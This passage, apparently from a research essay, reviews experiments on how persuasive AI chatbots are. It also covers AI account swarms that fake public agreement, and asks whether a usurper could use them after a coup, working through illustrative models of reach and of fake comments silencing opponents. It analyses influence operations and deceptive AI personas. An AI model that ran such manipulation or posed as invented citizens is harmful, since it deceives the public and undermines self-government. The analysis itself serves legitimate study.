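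*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in Science on both studies, calls the models persuasive, "although not extraordinarily" so. Vargiu and Nai are more impressed, noting that political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But that estimate comes from real campaigns, where people can ignore the ads.

### Newer models beat campaign adverts

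A fairer test compares adverts and chatbots within the same experiment. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) did this with 5,267 people, using real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive than the adverts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models, testing seven models on 19,145 people recruited through Prolific. The two issues were whether to raise the American minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their residents.

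In August 2025, some participants watched a real campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds in favour of the lower fees, while others talked to a chatbot. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for the video. This comparison is weaker, because a technical fault had blanked out the video and the researchers had to adapt a figure from the earlier study.

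In November 2025, they had newer chatbots argue against whatever view each participant already held. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 18.7 per cent of people to its side, net of the control group. OpenAI's GPT-5 shifted 15.6 per cent, Google's Gemini 3 14.7 per cent and xAI's Grok 4 11.8 per cent. The margins of error on these combined figures overlap, but the order was the same on both issues.

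These results also cast doubt on the idea that facts are what persuade people. The fact-heavy instruction, reused from the *Levers* study, made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but GPT-5 moved people only 11.0 points with it, compared with 20.4 when simply told to persuade. The number of explicit sources and figures in a conversation had almost no relationship with how far people moved. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to sign a petition, had the strongest relationship. But a chatbot may suggest a petition because the user is already changing their mind, so the calls did not necessarily cause the change.

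### A third to a half survives the month

Three of the research projects contacted people again about a month later. In December 2024, for another experiment in their 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues asked 5,198 people about immigrants' college fees. Five weeks later, 3,412 of them answered again.

| Experiment | What the points measure | Effect straight afterwards | Share left after about a month |
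|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Agreement, 0 to 100 | 9.4 on average | 36 to 42% (GPT-4o only) |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025, US voters | Candidate preference, 0 to 100 | 2 to 3 | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Share of people in favour | About 13 | About 38% (5 points) |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Average of three answers, 1 to 5 | 0.36 | 57% (0.21 points) |
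| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Share of people in favour | 11.8 to 18.7 by model | Not measured |

The two rows from the 2025 fee experiment come from the same participants, so persistence evidently depends on what researchers measure. In that experiment, a three-minute video of a teacher explaining his views had almost exactly the same effect as the chatbot, both immediately and five weeks later.

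The effect was measured only twice, so we can't tell when it faded. It may have dropped within days and then held steady, or declined gradually. After a coup, a ruler who wants people to stay at home for a week could use an effect that fades within a month, but to be accepted as legitimate he would need one that lasts much longer. Participants also returned to lives in which nobody was campaigning hard on the issue. A new ruler's broadcasts could prolong the effect, and his opponents' broadcasts could end it sooner.

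### Points on a scale are not people converted

An average shift of 8 points on an agreement scale measures how far opinions moved, so it does not mean that eight people in a hundred changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 8 points, in which case a firm opponent at 20 would still be a firm opponent at 28. Or one person in ten might have moved by 80 points and the rest not at all.

The number of people who change sides depends on how many started near the middle. In the 2025 fee experiment, the average answer rose by 0.36 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 9 per cent of its length, while the share of people in favour of the lower fees rose by about 13 points. The shift on the scale therefore understated the number of people who changed sides. With a more polarised public, it could easily overstate the number. The polls from Peru, Tunisia and Niger measured shares of people, so an 8-point shift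 on a scale cannot be added to 40 per cent approval.

The 2026 comparison did count people, which allows a rough comparison with German radio. The measure to use is the persuasion rate, which counts only people who received a message and did not already agree with it. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric, gives the standard formula. In its simplest form, if *d* is the rise in the share of people who agree, *r* is the share of people reached and *a* is the share who would have agreed anyway, then

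persuasion rate = *d* / (*r* × (1 − *a*)).

In the November 2025 experiment, everyone in the treatment group talked to a chatbot whose position they had initially opposed, so *r* is 1 and *a* is close to zero. That gives a persuasion rate of roughly 12 to 19 per cent, depending on the model, compared with the 9.8 per cent that Adena and colleagues estimated for five weeks of Nazi radio. But the radio figure comes from votes in an election, and the chatbot figures come from survey answers minutes after the conversation. If 40 per cent of the chatbots' effect lasted a month, their persuasion rate would be between 5 and 8 per cent. One conversation with a 2025 chatbot may thus be about as persuasive, for the people it reaches, as the 1933 radio campaign.

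### How reach shrinks the effect

The effect on a whole country also depends on how many people have these conversations and how long the effect lasts. For illustration, if a conversation moves opinion by 8 points and 20 per cent of the population has one, the national average moves by 8 × 0.20 = 1.6 points. If 40 per cent of the effect persists after a month, about 0.6 points remain.

Channels differ far more in how many people they reach than in their effect on each person. The table compares three channels, and all its inputs are guesses except the reach of paid invitations, which comes from a trial. Posts in social feeds get a smaller effect, 5.5 points, because people read them instead of having a conversation.

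| Channel | Effect on those reached | Reach | National shift at once | After a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid invitations to chat | 8 | 0.9% | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Posts in social feeds | 5.5 | 30% | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Assistants that people already consult | 8 | 60% | 4.8 | 1.9 |

A reach of 60 per cent is generous. Chen and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that six leading assistants had 121 million daily users in March 2025, or about 1.5 per cent of the world's population. Use has grown since, but people who use an assistant do not necessarily discuss the new ruler with it.

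An assistant can, however, come back to the subject. Suppose that a person has one such conversation a month, and that each adds 8 points to whatever is left of the earlier ones. The total effect after each conversation, *x*, levels off where

*x* = 8 + 0.4*x*, and so *x* = 13.3 points.

It would be 5.3 just before the next conversation. This probably overstates the chatbot's effect, since people tire of hearing the same case. The effect would also take several months to build up, so it would not help a ruler in his first week.

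### Is attention the real limit?

Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that attention limits mass persuasion more than argument quality does. They start from the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. Experimenters pay people to receive the message, so they measure only acceptance, but a campaign has to get people's attention first.

To see how hard this is, the researchers bought adverts on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot about politics. The first batch cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. They then offered participants a dollar. That advert reached 8,253 people and produced 73 conversations in which the user made at least two statements, a rate of 0.9 per cent. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations. With a lasting effect of 5 points, these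 would yield some 57,000 votes.

The study's cost comparison is less informative. It puts the price of a persuaded voter at $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by video advert. But the researchers assumed that a chatbot keeps all of its experimental effect in the real world and that a video keeps only 1 per cent, the lowest estimate from 12 experts. The median estimate was 14 per cent, which would cut the video price to about $7. A ruler who has seized the television stations also doesn't pay for airtime. His difficulty would be getting people to talk to the chatbot, since 99 per cent of those who see the invitation ignore it.

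Hackenburg and colleagues largely agree. They describe people's attention as a critical bottleneck, because long conversations full of information are the most persuasive and probably also the hardest to get people to have. People's dislike of such contact may make this even harder. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the United States and Britain were asked to imagine a campaigner or a chatbot trying to change their minds on an issue. The paper reports penalties both for trying to persuade people and for using AI.

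The best reply to the attention argument is that people already choose to consult AI assistants, so whoever controlled a popular one would not have to recruit people to talk to it. Chen and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that malicious actors who gained control of such systems could run persuasion campaigns quickly and on a large scale. The 2025 paper adds that users may become easier to persuade as they come to trust a chatbot, though its experiments covered only single conversations.

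This reply is right about reach, but a ruler's control of an AI assistant would be hard to keep secret. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. An assistant that began praising a general the morning after his coup would arouse the same suspicion. Most rulers would also have to gain control of a foreign company's product, or block it and win users for a domestic one from scratch.

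Attention may be easier to get in the week of a coup than in an ordinary election campaign. People who would never discuss college fees with an AI assistant might ask it whether the banks will open tomorrow. An assistant under the ruler's control could answer that the streets are calm and most officials are at their desks. This would encourage acquiescence without any argument about who should govern. But people this eager for news would also turn to foreign broadcasters and relatives in other towns, who might tell them otherwise.

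### Opinions given without fear and without a rival

None of these experiments covered an unlawful seizure of power. Participants gave their views on policies and election candidates, so the results measure approval rather than willingness to obey, although people did sign real petitions after similar conversations in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). The first round of conversations in *Levers* covered ten issues, chosen partly because public support for them was moderate. People could hold much firmer opinions about whether soldiers may arrest a president.

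Participants had no reason to be afraid, either. They had agreed to take part in research, and those in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Under a new ruler, people might suspect that the assistant reports what they type. A frightened opponent could pretend to be persuaded and then give the safe answer in the survey. The measured effect would be large, but much of it would be preference falsification. Researchers could separate the two only with a method that hides individual answers, like the birthday question in Tunisia. The chatbot would also be less persuasive, because it can't answer objections that people conceal.

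Each participant also heard only one side. Some Americans talked to a pro-Harris model and others to a pro-Trump one, but the published effects are for a one-sided conversation compared with none. Suppose that a ruler's chatbot reaches 20 per cent of the population and an equally persuasive opposition chatbot reaches 15 per cent. If the effects simply cancel, the ruler's gain falls from 1.6 points to 0.4. Opponents have the tools to compete. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) points out that campaigns in democracies already hold two-way text conversations with voters on a large scale. A ruler could try to silence opponents by shutting down the networks they use, but that might also cut off his own chatbot.

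The participants were members of the public, mostly people who answer surveys for money. Reweighting the *Levers* sample to match the British population by age, sex and education hardly changed the results, but it can't show how colonels or judges would respond. An officer deciding whether to join a coup also wants to know what other units will do, whereas no participant's best choice in these experiments depended on what anyone else decided.

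## AI against professional persuaders: whether people also act

A chatbot that raised a new ruler's approval by ten points would do little for him if people still refused to obey. Two studies released in 2026 measured both what people thought and what they did after talking to an AI model. Like the *Levers* study, both have Kobi Hackenburg as first author and paid people on Prolific to have a conversation. They extend the earlier evidence but are not an independent check on it.

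### AI against debaters and fundraisers

The first three experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* were about opinions on ten British policies, including whether to keep the monarchy and whether to punish protesters who block roads more harshly. They involved 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a human persuader or an AI model, without saying which, or to a control conversation with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders came from five groups.

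| Group | Experience and preparation |
|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Ordinary Prolific users |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament |
| Elite debaters | World championship debaters, with about five practice conversations each |
| Coached elite debaters | Debaters with a tool for practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said at key moments |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations |

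AI changed opinions more than the experts did. The experts had time to research the issues and could win bonuses of £1,000, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain their results. Compared with the control group, the canvassers moved people by 6.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and AI moved them 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. The debaters were still less persuasive than AI after coaching.

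### At human speed, the advantage disappears

To find out where the advantage came from, the researchers limited some of the AI models to the pace of the elite debaters, with messages averaging about 51 words and each arriving after a delay of about 92 seconds. Under these limits, the coached debaters did as well as the AI.

The limits cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, but they found it more human. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasive effect between AI and people.

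AI therefore seems to have won by saying more in the time available, rather than by arguing each point better. The experiment doesn't quite prove this, because it restricted length and speed together, and a shorter message loses explanations and examples as well as claims. But the result makes it less plausible that AI has some mysterious talent for persuasion.

Humans might still compete with AI when they can speak instead of type, and when their audience already knows and trusts them. The human persuaders produced 51 words in 92 seconds, or about 33 words a minute, which is far slower than ordinary speech. They could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and the paper acknowledges that this may have slowed them down. A general who telephones a colonel would not face these limits. The paper adds that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the audience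 already knows and trusts, and an officer deciding whether to join a coup hears mainly from such people. AI's speed would matter more for persuading a hundred thousand clerks, who are too many for a general to telephone.

### Real money for a charity

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity. The researchers instructed the AI to explain what an individual donation achieves.

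Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6. The June version of the paper reported effects of 17.2 and 6.4 pence. In that version, the share who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and donors gave about 13 pence more.

This is better evidence than a survey answer, because people who donated ended up with less money. But they were giving away part of a pound they had just received. When the researchers gave participants another pound in September 2026, typically four and a half months later, they could not detect a remaining effect on donations. In the other experiments, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

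### Signing, giving and clicking

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, released in April 2026, reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition, for example against facial recognition or the risk of nuclear war. A signature counted only if they opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

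The first experiment, with 8,000 people, also offered them ways to help the organisation that took money or effort.

| Act | Effect of the AI conversation |
|---|---|
| Signing the petition | 12.8 points more people |
| Leaving money they had raised with the organisation instead of switching it to another charity | 11.3 points more people |
| Donating from a bonus of £0.50 to £4 | 8 pence more on average |
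| Clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money | 2.3 more clicks on average |

The result for clicking, the only task that required sustained effort, is the least reliable. It is no longer statistically significant without a petition about child poverty. The second experiment, in March 2026, used newer models, some different petitions and other ways of persuading people. It found a larger effect on signing, 19.7 points, but did not repeat the clicking task.

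A separate team, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), found a similar difference between signing petitions and donating money. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, they tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Their control group read cards with one-sided arguments, which are harder for an AI to beat than a chat about something else. On questions of public policy, people who talked to the AI were more willing to sign a petition than people who read the cards, but the difference in donations was not significant.

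The same experiments offer some evidence that manipulative tactics do not work best. When the researchers told the model to use such tactics, which include appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3 per cent of its replies on public policy contained at least one, compared with 8.8 per cent when they gave it only a hidden goal. The extra manipulation made no significant difference to what people believed about policy or did about it.

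Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested their own company's model. Their most useful finding for this question may be that Indian participants responded differently from British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A result from paid British participants may therefore be a poor predictor of how people would respond in a country where a coup is likely.

### What changed opinions did not predict what people did

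The petition study found no sign that the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures, so opinion polls may be a poor guide to behaviour. Its first experiment compared 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation. The correlation between their effects on support for the petition and on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The second experiment compared eight strategies. The AI could

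- arouse emotion about the issue;
- help the person plan when and where to act;
- describe the person as someone who acts on their values;
- lead them from small commitments to larger ones;
- have them imagine regretting that they did nothing;
- give facts about the issue;
- give facts about what one person's action achieves;
- mix any of these as it saw fit.

The mixture raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by planning at 21.2 and growing commitments at 20.6. Facts about the issue raised it the least, by 16.2 points, although they were among the best ways to change opinions. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.18.

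These correlations compare methods of persuasion, so they do not show that a person's opinion is unrelated to their behaviour. They are also imprecise. With eight strategies, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The best and worst strategies also differed by only 7.5 points in signing, which makes a pattern hard to find. The result for facts is more convincing because it appeared in both experiments. In the first, how much people felt they had learned correlated closely with how far a method changed opinions, but not with how many signatures it produced.

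The study's most important result for a new ruler, though exploratory, is that opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Polls and behaviour could therefore diverge. In an invented town of 1,000 people, 400 support the new ruler and 100 of them attend his rallies. If a campaign persuades 60 opponents to say that they support him, but none of them attends, his approval rises from 40 to 46 per cent and the rallies stay the same size. If it instead persuades 60 existing supporters to start attending, the rallies grow from 100 to 160 people and his approval stays at 40 per cent.

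A pollster could therefore miss compliance that persuasion had produced, or record a swing in opinion that produced no compliance. Conversations that get supporters to turn out would be useful to a ruler who needs a crowd, as Erdoğan did in 2016. They would be less useful for securing acquiescence, because a clerk who supports the new ruler will probably come to work anyway. The ruler needs to influence clerks who do not support him, and such people's behaviour seems to have changed less.

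### Attention outside a paid study

The researchers in both projects paid participants about £12 an hour and warn that it may be hard to get as much engagement elsewhere. Campaigns that contact voters uninvited get far less. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that a campaign's AI assistant texted more than 1.1 million people in the state before a court election and that just over 10,000 (about 0.9 per cent) replied. If the assistant had changed the behaviour of those who replied by the full 12.8 points, the average effect across everyone contacted would have been about 0.1 points.

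Ordinary campaign texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in a trial during the 2018 American midterm elections, according to Northeastern Global News' *political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*. This doesn't contradict the petition result, because voting takes more effort than signing a petition online, and a text is not a conversation.

Trust may be harder still to produce. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes a trial with about 148,000 voters around Houston, chosen because a model predicted that they would distrust election officials. Roughly half received videos, texts, television spots, adverts and postcards about the laws that protect elections. The campaign did not increase their trust. It did not use AI conversations, but it ran for weeks on behalf of an established institution,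 and a usurper would start from a weaker position.

### How far a petition resembles obedience

The petition study and the donation study both describe the acts they measured, signing a petition and giving £1, as relatively undemanding. Participants could sign or give without fear of losing a job or going to prison. Signing a petition also expresses support, so it is closer to approval than to acquiescence.

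Getting people to report for work under a new ruler is in one respect easier than getting them to sign a petition. The petition experiments had to get people to act, whereas a clerk who acquiesces only has to carry on as before, and she needs her wages. AI might therefore have little persuading to do. Persuading her would be harder during a general strike, when her colleagues expect her to stay at home. Neither study tried to talk people out of something they and their friends had already decided to do.

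Obeying an order is even less like the actions tested in the experiments. A small push could get thousands of people to sign a free petition on a subject they care about, because many are almost willing to sign already. The same push might not lead any police officers to arrest a judge, since few are close to being willing. As in Ghana's coups, each officer's choice would also depend on what he expected the others to do.

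Whether people protest also depends on how many others they expect to join. In *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues asked university students in Hong Kong whether they planned to join an upcoming protest and how many others they expected to go. The day before the protest, the researchers gave some of the students true information about other people's plans. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, and those who learned that it would be lower became more likely. They seem to have treated other people's attendance as a substitute for their own.

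A ruler who convinced such people that the streets would be empty might lead some of them to protest. The result may not hold after a violent coup. The same message could then keep nearly everyone at home, because protesters are safer in a large crowd and easy to arrest in a small one.

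## Networks of AI accounts and the appearance of agreement

If a chatbot tells someone that nobody will join tomorrow's protest, she has only the chatbot's claim to go on. But she may reach the same conclusion herself if dozens of accounts that seem to belong to her neighbours say they are staying at home. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that AI could let one operator run thousands of such accounts at once. The 22 authors, who include computer scientists, psychologists and the journalist Maria Ressa, call such a network a malicious AI swarm. One of its main uses would be to create synthetic consensus, a false appearance of agreement meant to change what people think others believe.

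### From copied posts to invented neighbours

Governments and their supporters have faked public agreement with simpler tools for years. *Electronic Armies or Cyber Knights?* (2021) credits the researcher Marc Owen Jones with documenting, as early as 2016, centrally commanded accounts that tweeted together to promote authoritarian narratives or drown out talk of human rights. Simple bots, accounts controlled by software, repeat the same text on a schedule. They are cheap but easy to catch, because people acting independently rarely post identical sentences in the same minute.

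Human operators can write more varied posts, but they cost more and work more slowly. The Russian Internet Research Agency used them on Twitter in 2016. Schroeder and colleagues note that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency also wanted to spread doubt and distrust, so it may not have failed completely.

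The agents in a swarm would keep their identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different words and adjust to people's responses. They would need little human supervision and could work on several platforms. For example, an agent posing as a retired bus driver might spend months complaining about fares in a neighbourhood group, then post after a coup that he is relieved somebody has finally taken charge. Another agent, posing as a nurse, might argue with him for two days before agreeing.

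The accounts would take time to become credible, however. If a usurper created the bus driver's account on the morning of the coup, it would have no history, so he would need to start months earlier. The swarm might then save him time after the seizure, but it would lengthen the preparations and give others more chances to discover them.

### How much of this exists

The 2025 paper combines published findings with forecasts and reports no new experiment. It presents the harms it describes as "conditional claims". It cites findings that AI can write falsehoods which people rate as more human-like than those written by humans, and that conversations with AI have changed firmly held beliefs in laboratory settings. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images, appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. None of this evidence shows thousands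 of agents working together to create the false appearance of a majority.

Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a swarm could gradually spread doubt about courts and electoral commissions until people found emergency rule acceptable, perhaps with endorsements from invented civic leaders. This would happen before a self-coup, much as Fujimori spent months discrediting Peru's Congress before his.

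*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Africa by some of the same researchers, is more cautious. It found no clear evidence as of October 2026 that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. It divides the use of AI in such operations into four levels.

| Level | Who runs the campaign | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
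| AI-assisted content | People, who use AI to write, translate or vary messages | One state-backed campaign published more after adopting AI, with no detected loss of credibility in a survey experiment |
| Coordinated personas | People, who direct many accounts with different invented identities | Probably an AI-assisted pro-government network that a report identified on X in Rwanda |
| Adaptive campaigns | AI agents, which change messages or targets with less supervision | Simulations and tests of components |
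| Goal-revising swarms | AI agents, which also change the campaign's intermediate goals | Speculative |

According to the Africa paper, teams of people and AI will probably come before autonomous swarms. AI would supply the volume and variety of content, but a usurper would still have to recruit people to contribute local knowledge, established accounts and their own reputations.

### How fake comments could silence real people

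People judge how much support a new ruler has from what they see and hear around them. Critics who think they are in the minority may keep quiet, which makes criticism look even rarer to others. The German survey researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this the spiral of silence. Fake accounts could start such a spiral without changing anyone's opinion of the ruler.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 opponents and 40 supporters of a new ruler read the same local news page every day. They are more willing to comment when others seem to agree with them. If *v* is the share of yesterday's comments that opposed the ruler, then 60*v* opponents and 40(1 − *v*) supporters comment today. A swarm adds *F* comments in his favour. The share of today's comments that oppose him is

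60*v* / (60*v* + 40(1 − *v*) + *F*).

The table starts from a day when 60 per cent of comments oppose him, which matches what the readers really think.

| Fake comments a day | At the start | After 1 day | After 4 days | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 10 | 60% | 58% | 54% | 52% |
| 20 | 60% | 50% | 33% | 25% |

Without fakes, the majority gradually silences the minority. With 20 fakes a day, the ruler's opponents look like a small minority within a week, although they are still 60 of the 100 real readers. The ruler has gained acquiescence but not approval, because his opponents have stopped saying what they think but haven't changed their minds.

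This is a simulation of imaginary people, and the result depends on how strongly they are assumed to react to what they see. If everybody kept commenting as often as at the start, 20 fakes a day would reduce the opposing share only to 50 per cent. Some people may also speak up because others are silent, as some students in Hong Kong became more likely to protest when they learned that turnout would be low.

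### Tests of the separate steps

Fake comments change what readers believe about public opinion. Zerback and Töpfl (2021), in *Forged Examples as Disinformation*, found that a few forged comments were enough to bias readers' perceptions in the direction the forger wanted. The study did not look specifically at AI-written comments, but this should make little difference to readers who cannot tell who wrote them.

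Comments also affect what readers do. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, tested this on about a million Facebook users in the United States, using paid posts from Color of Change, a racial justice organisation. Each of four groups saw the same posts with either no comments, two supportive ones, two opposing ones or one of each. Real users had written all the comments in an earlier phase. The researchers hid new comments as they arrived so that participants would not influence each other.

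Two opposing comments increased reactions, comments and shares by roughly 43 per cent and clicks on the link by 15 per cent, compared with no comments. Supportive comments had little effect on any of these. In a separate survey experiment on Prolific, opposing comments made attitudes less progressive and reduced donations to the organisation by 7.2 per cent, with no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats.

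If this pattern holds after a coup, fake praise under a ruler's announcement would achieve little. Hostile comments under an opposition leader's post would do more damage, but they would also bring the post more attention. It is less clear that the comments in the study changed readers' view of what most people thought. Donati and Song's main explanation is that opposing comments stand out and distract readers from the post's message, though they mention learning about social norms as another possibility.

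It is harder to establish whether people then speak up or fall silent. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested whether approval makes people post more. They selected 2,442 posts and comments by relatively inexperienced Reddit users and gave most of these users a symbolic award, either from an apparent human or from an openly identified bot. The accompanying message praised the user's logic, empathy or integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery.

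The awards did not make people post more over the next twelve hours. Lottery awards from the bot seemed to make them post less, though the researchers did not correct this result for the many comparisons they made. One award is a much weaker signal than a page full of agreement, and the researchers avoided political subjects. They also tested encouragement, while a usurper would mainly want to discourage opponents. None of these three experiments measured whether people stopped speaking when they thought they were outnumbered.

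### AI agents in a group of people

The 2025 swarm paper, citing a 2018 study by Damon Centola and others, also suggests that AI agents could tip a group into a new norm. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) have since tested something similar with people and AI agents in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. In each of 40 rounds, participants formed random pairs and described the same abstract shape without knowing who their partner was. Each then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. The researchers measured agreement by how similar all the descriptions were in the final round.

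| Share of AI agents | Agreement compared with an all-human group |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8.0% higher |
| 33.3% | 23.1% lower |
| 50% | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | About 4% higher |

A few agents helped people agree on how to describe a shape, mostly by adapting to the people's descriptions. When agents made up a third or half of the group, neither the people nor the agents fully adapted to the other, and agreement fell. When agents made up three quarters, people adopted the agents' way of describing the shape. Adding fake members therefore doesn't steadily increase agreement, and a usurper who controlled a third of the accounts in a discussion might make it more divided. That could still help him if it stopped his opponents from organising.

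The researchers also told some agents to stick to their own descriptions, much as a committed minority would. In groups where a third of the members were AI, this reduced agreement by a further 9.6 per cent but gave the agents much more influence over the ideas in the descriptions that emerged.

The agents' descriptions were much more alike from the start than people's were, because the agents shared the same training. This similarity helped them pull the group in one direction. In a secret campaign, it might also help investigators find the agents, since detection relies on accounts being suspiciously similar. Describing shapes is also very different from politics, because nobody starts with a firm opinion about the shapes or risks arrest for disagreeing.

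### Countries where most people are offline

The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 36 per cent of people in its Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 per cent worldwide. In a country with that regional rate of internet use, a swarm that reached 30 per cent of internet users would show its posts directly to only about 11 per cent of the population. Radio was still the most widely used source of news in the 38 African countries that Afrobarometer surveyed in 2024 and 2025.

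Schroeder and colleagues argue in the Africa paper that this limits the danger less than it seems. The people who are online include many journalists, civil servants, teachers, politicians and religious leaders. A radio presenter who sees hundreds of posts welcoming a new ruler may tell listeners that the country supports him. The listeners never see the accounts, so they miss any clues that the posts were fake, and an online correction may not reach them. This is a plausible account of how online claims travel, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

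It also suggests that officials might be more exposed than the general public. A civil servant deciding whether to comply may use the same platforms as journalists and see much the same posts. But she can ask colleagues what they intend to do, and AI accounts can't easily imitate people she sees every day.

Foreign observers have fewer such checks. Diplomats, election monitors and journalists who use social media to judge public opinion may mistake agreement among a small online population for national support. A snapshot of Malian Twitter, for example, contained only 56,505 accounts identified as Malian, in a country of more than 20 million people.

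Where institutions are weak, the side with the best technology doesn't always have the advantage. Language models perform worse in many African languages than in English, so their posts may contain mistakes that local people notice. But platforms find it harder to detect fakes in those languages for the same reason. Ethiopia's government already organises officials, paid influencers and supporters abroad into what researchers call a "media army", and AI could help it write and translate posts. A usurper without such an organisation would find it harder to create the appearance of agreement.

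A sitting government can also retaliate when a platform removes its accounts. During Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook suspended government-linked accounts for coordinated deception, and the authorities then blocked Facebook. Blocking a platform protects a ruler from losing an argument there, but also cuts his supporters off from its audience.

### Tunisia, July 2021: agreement from abroad

Among the seizures of power covered by the earlier polls, Tunisia's has the best-documented use of online crowds. The hashtag "Tunisians revolt against the Brotherhood" began trending on Twitter as President Kais Saied suspended parliament. The hashtag referred to the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the governments of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates oppose.

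The New Arab's *Social media manipulation spikes amid Tunisia crisis* describes an analysis of 12,000 tweets from 6,800 accounts. Jones told the site that mostly Emirati and Saudi influencers were behind the campaign, and the analysis also found bots and fake accounts. The accounts averaged fewer than two tweets each, which does not suggest a few machines posting all day. Many of the most influential participants were apparently real people with large followings, presenting Tunisian politics from abroad.

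Jones writes in *Anti-Democratic Disinformation, Fueled by the Gulf, Dominates Arabic Twitter* that people searching for Arabic tweets about the seizure would mostly have found this one interpretation. The tweets drowned out Tunisians, including those who agreed with the hashtag. But he accepts that many Tunisians apparently did support Saied. Network analysis can show who posted the tweets and who shared them, but not how many Tunisians read or believed them.

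There are good reasons to doubt that the hashtag persuaded Tunisians to accept the seizure. *Why many Tunisians are celebrating President Saied's decision* (Aliriza, 2021) describes demonstrations in which thousands of people in a dozen cities had called for parliament's dissolution, so protesters could see in the street that others agreed with them. Online mobilisation inside the country also seems to have begun earlier and on another platform, since Sadiki (2021) considers a two-week Facebook campaign before the seizure essential to explaining it. A clear majority probably supported Saied's measures anyway, even allowing for opponents who hid their views from pollsters.

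The campaign is more likely to have influenced how people elsewhere understood that majority. Twitter users in other Arab countries could easily have concluded that Tunisians had risen up against Islamism, rather than out of anger about the pandemic and the economy. But the campaign did not control foreign opinion either. The day after the seizure, Aliriza complained that international commentators had been quick to condemn it as a coup.

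### When people suspect that support is fake

A sceptic can reply that synthetic consensus will stop working once people know about it. Ten comments are good evidence of public opinion if ten people wrote them independently, but if one operator wrote them all, they show only what that operator wants people to think.

Suppose a reader has no idea whether most people in her town support the new ruler. She assumes that each comment she reads has a 60 per cent chance of favouring him if most people support him, and a 40 per cent chance if they don't. She then reads ten comments, all in his favour. If she is certain they are independent, each one multiplies the odds that he has majority support by 1.5, and she ends up about 98 per cent sure that he does.

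Now suppose that she sees a one in ten chance that a single operator wrote all ten comments and would have done so whatever the town thought. The odds become

(0.9 × 0.6¹⁰ + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 1.05,

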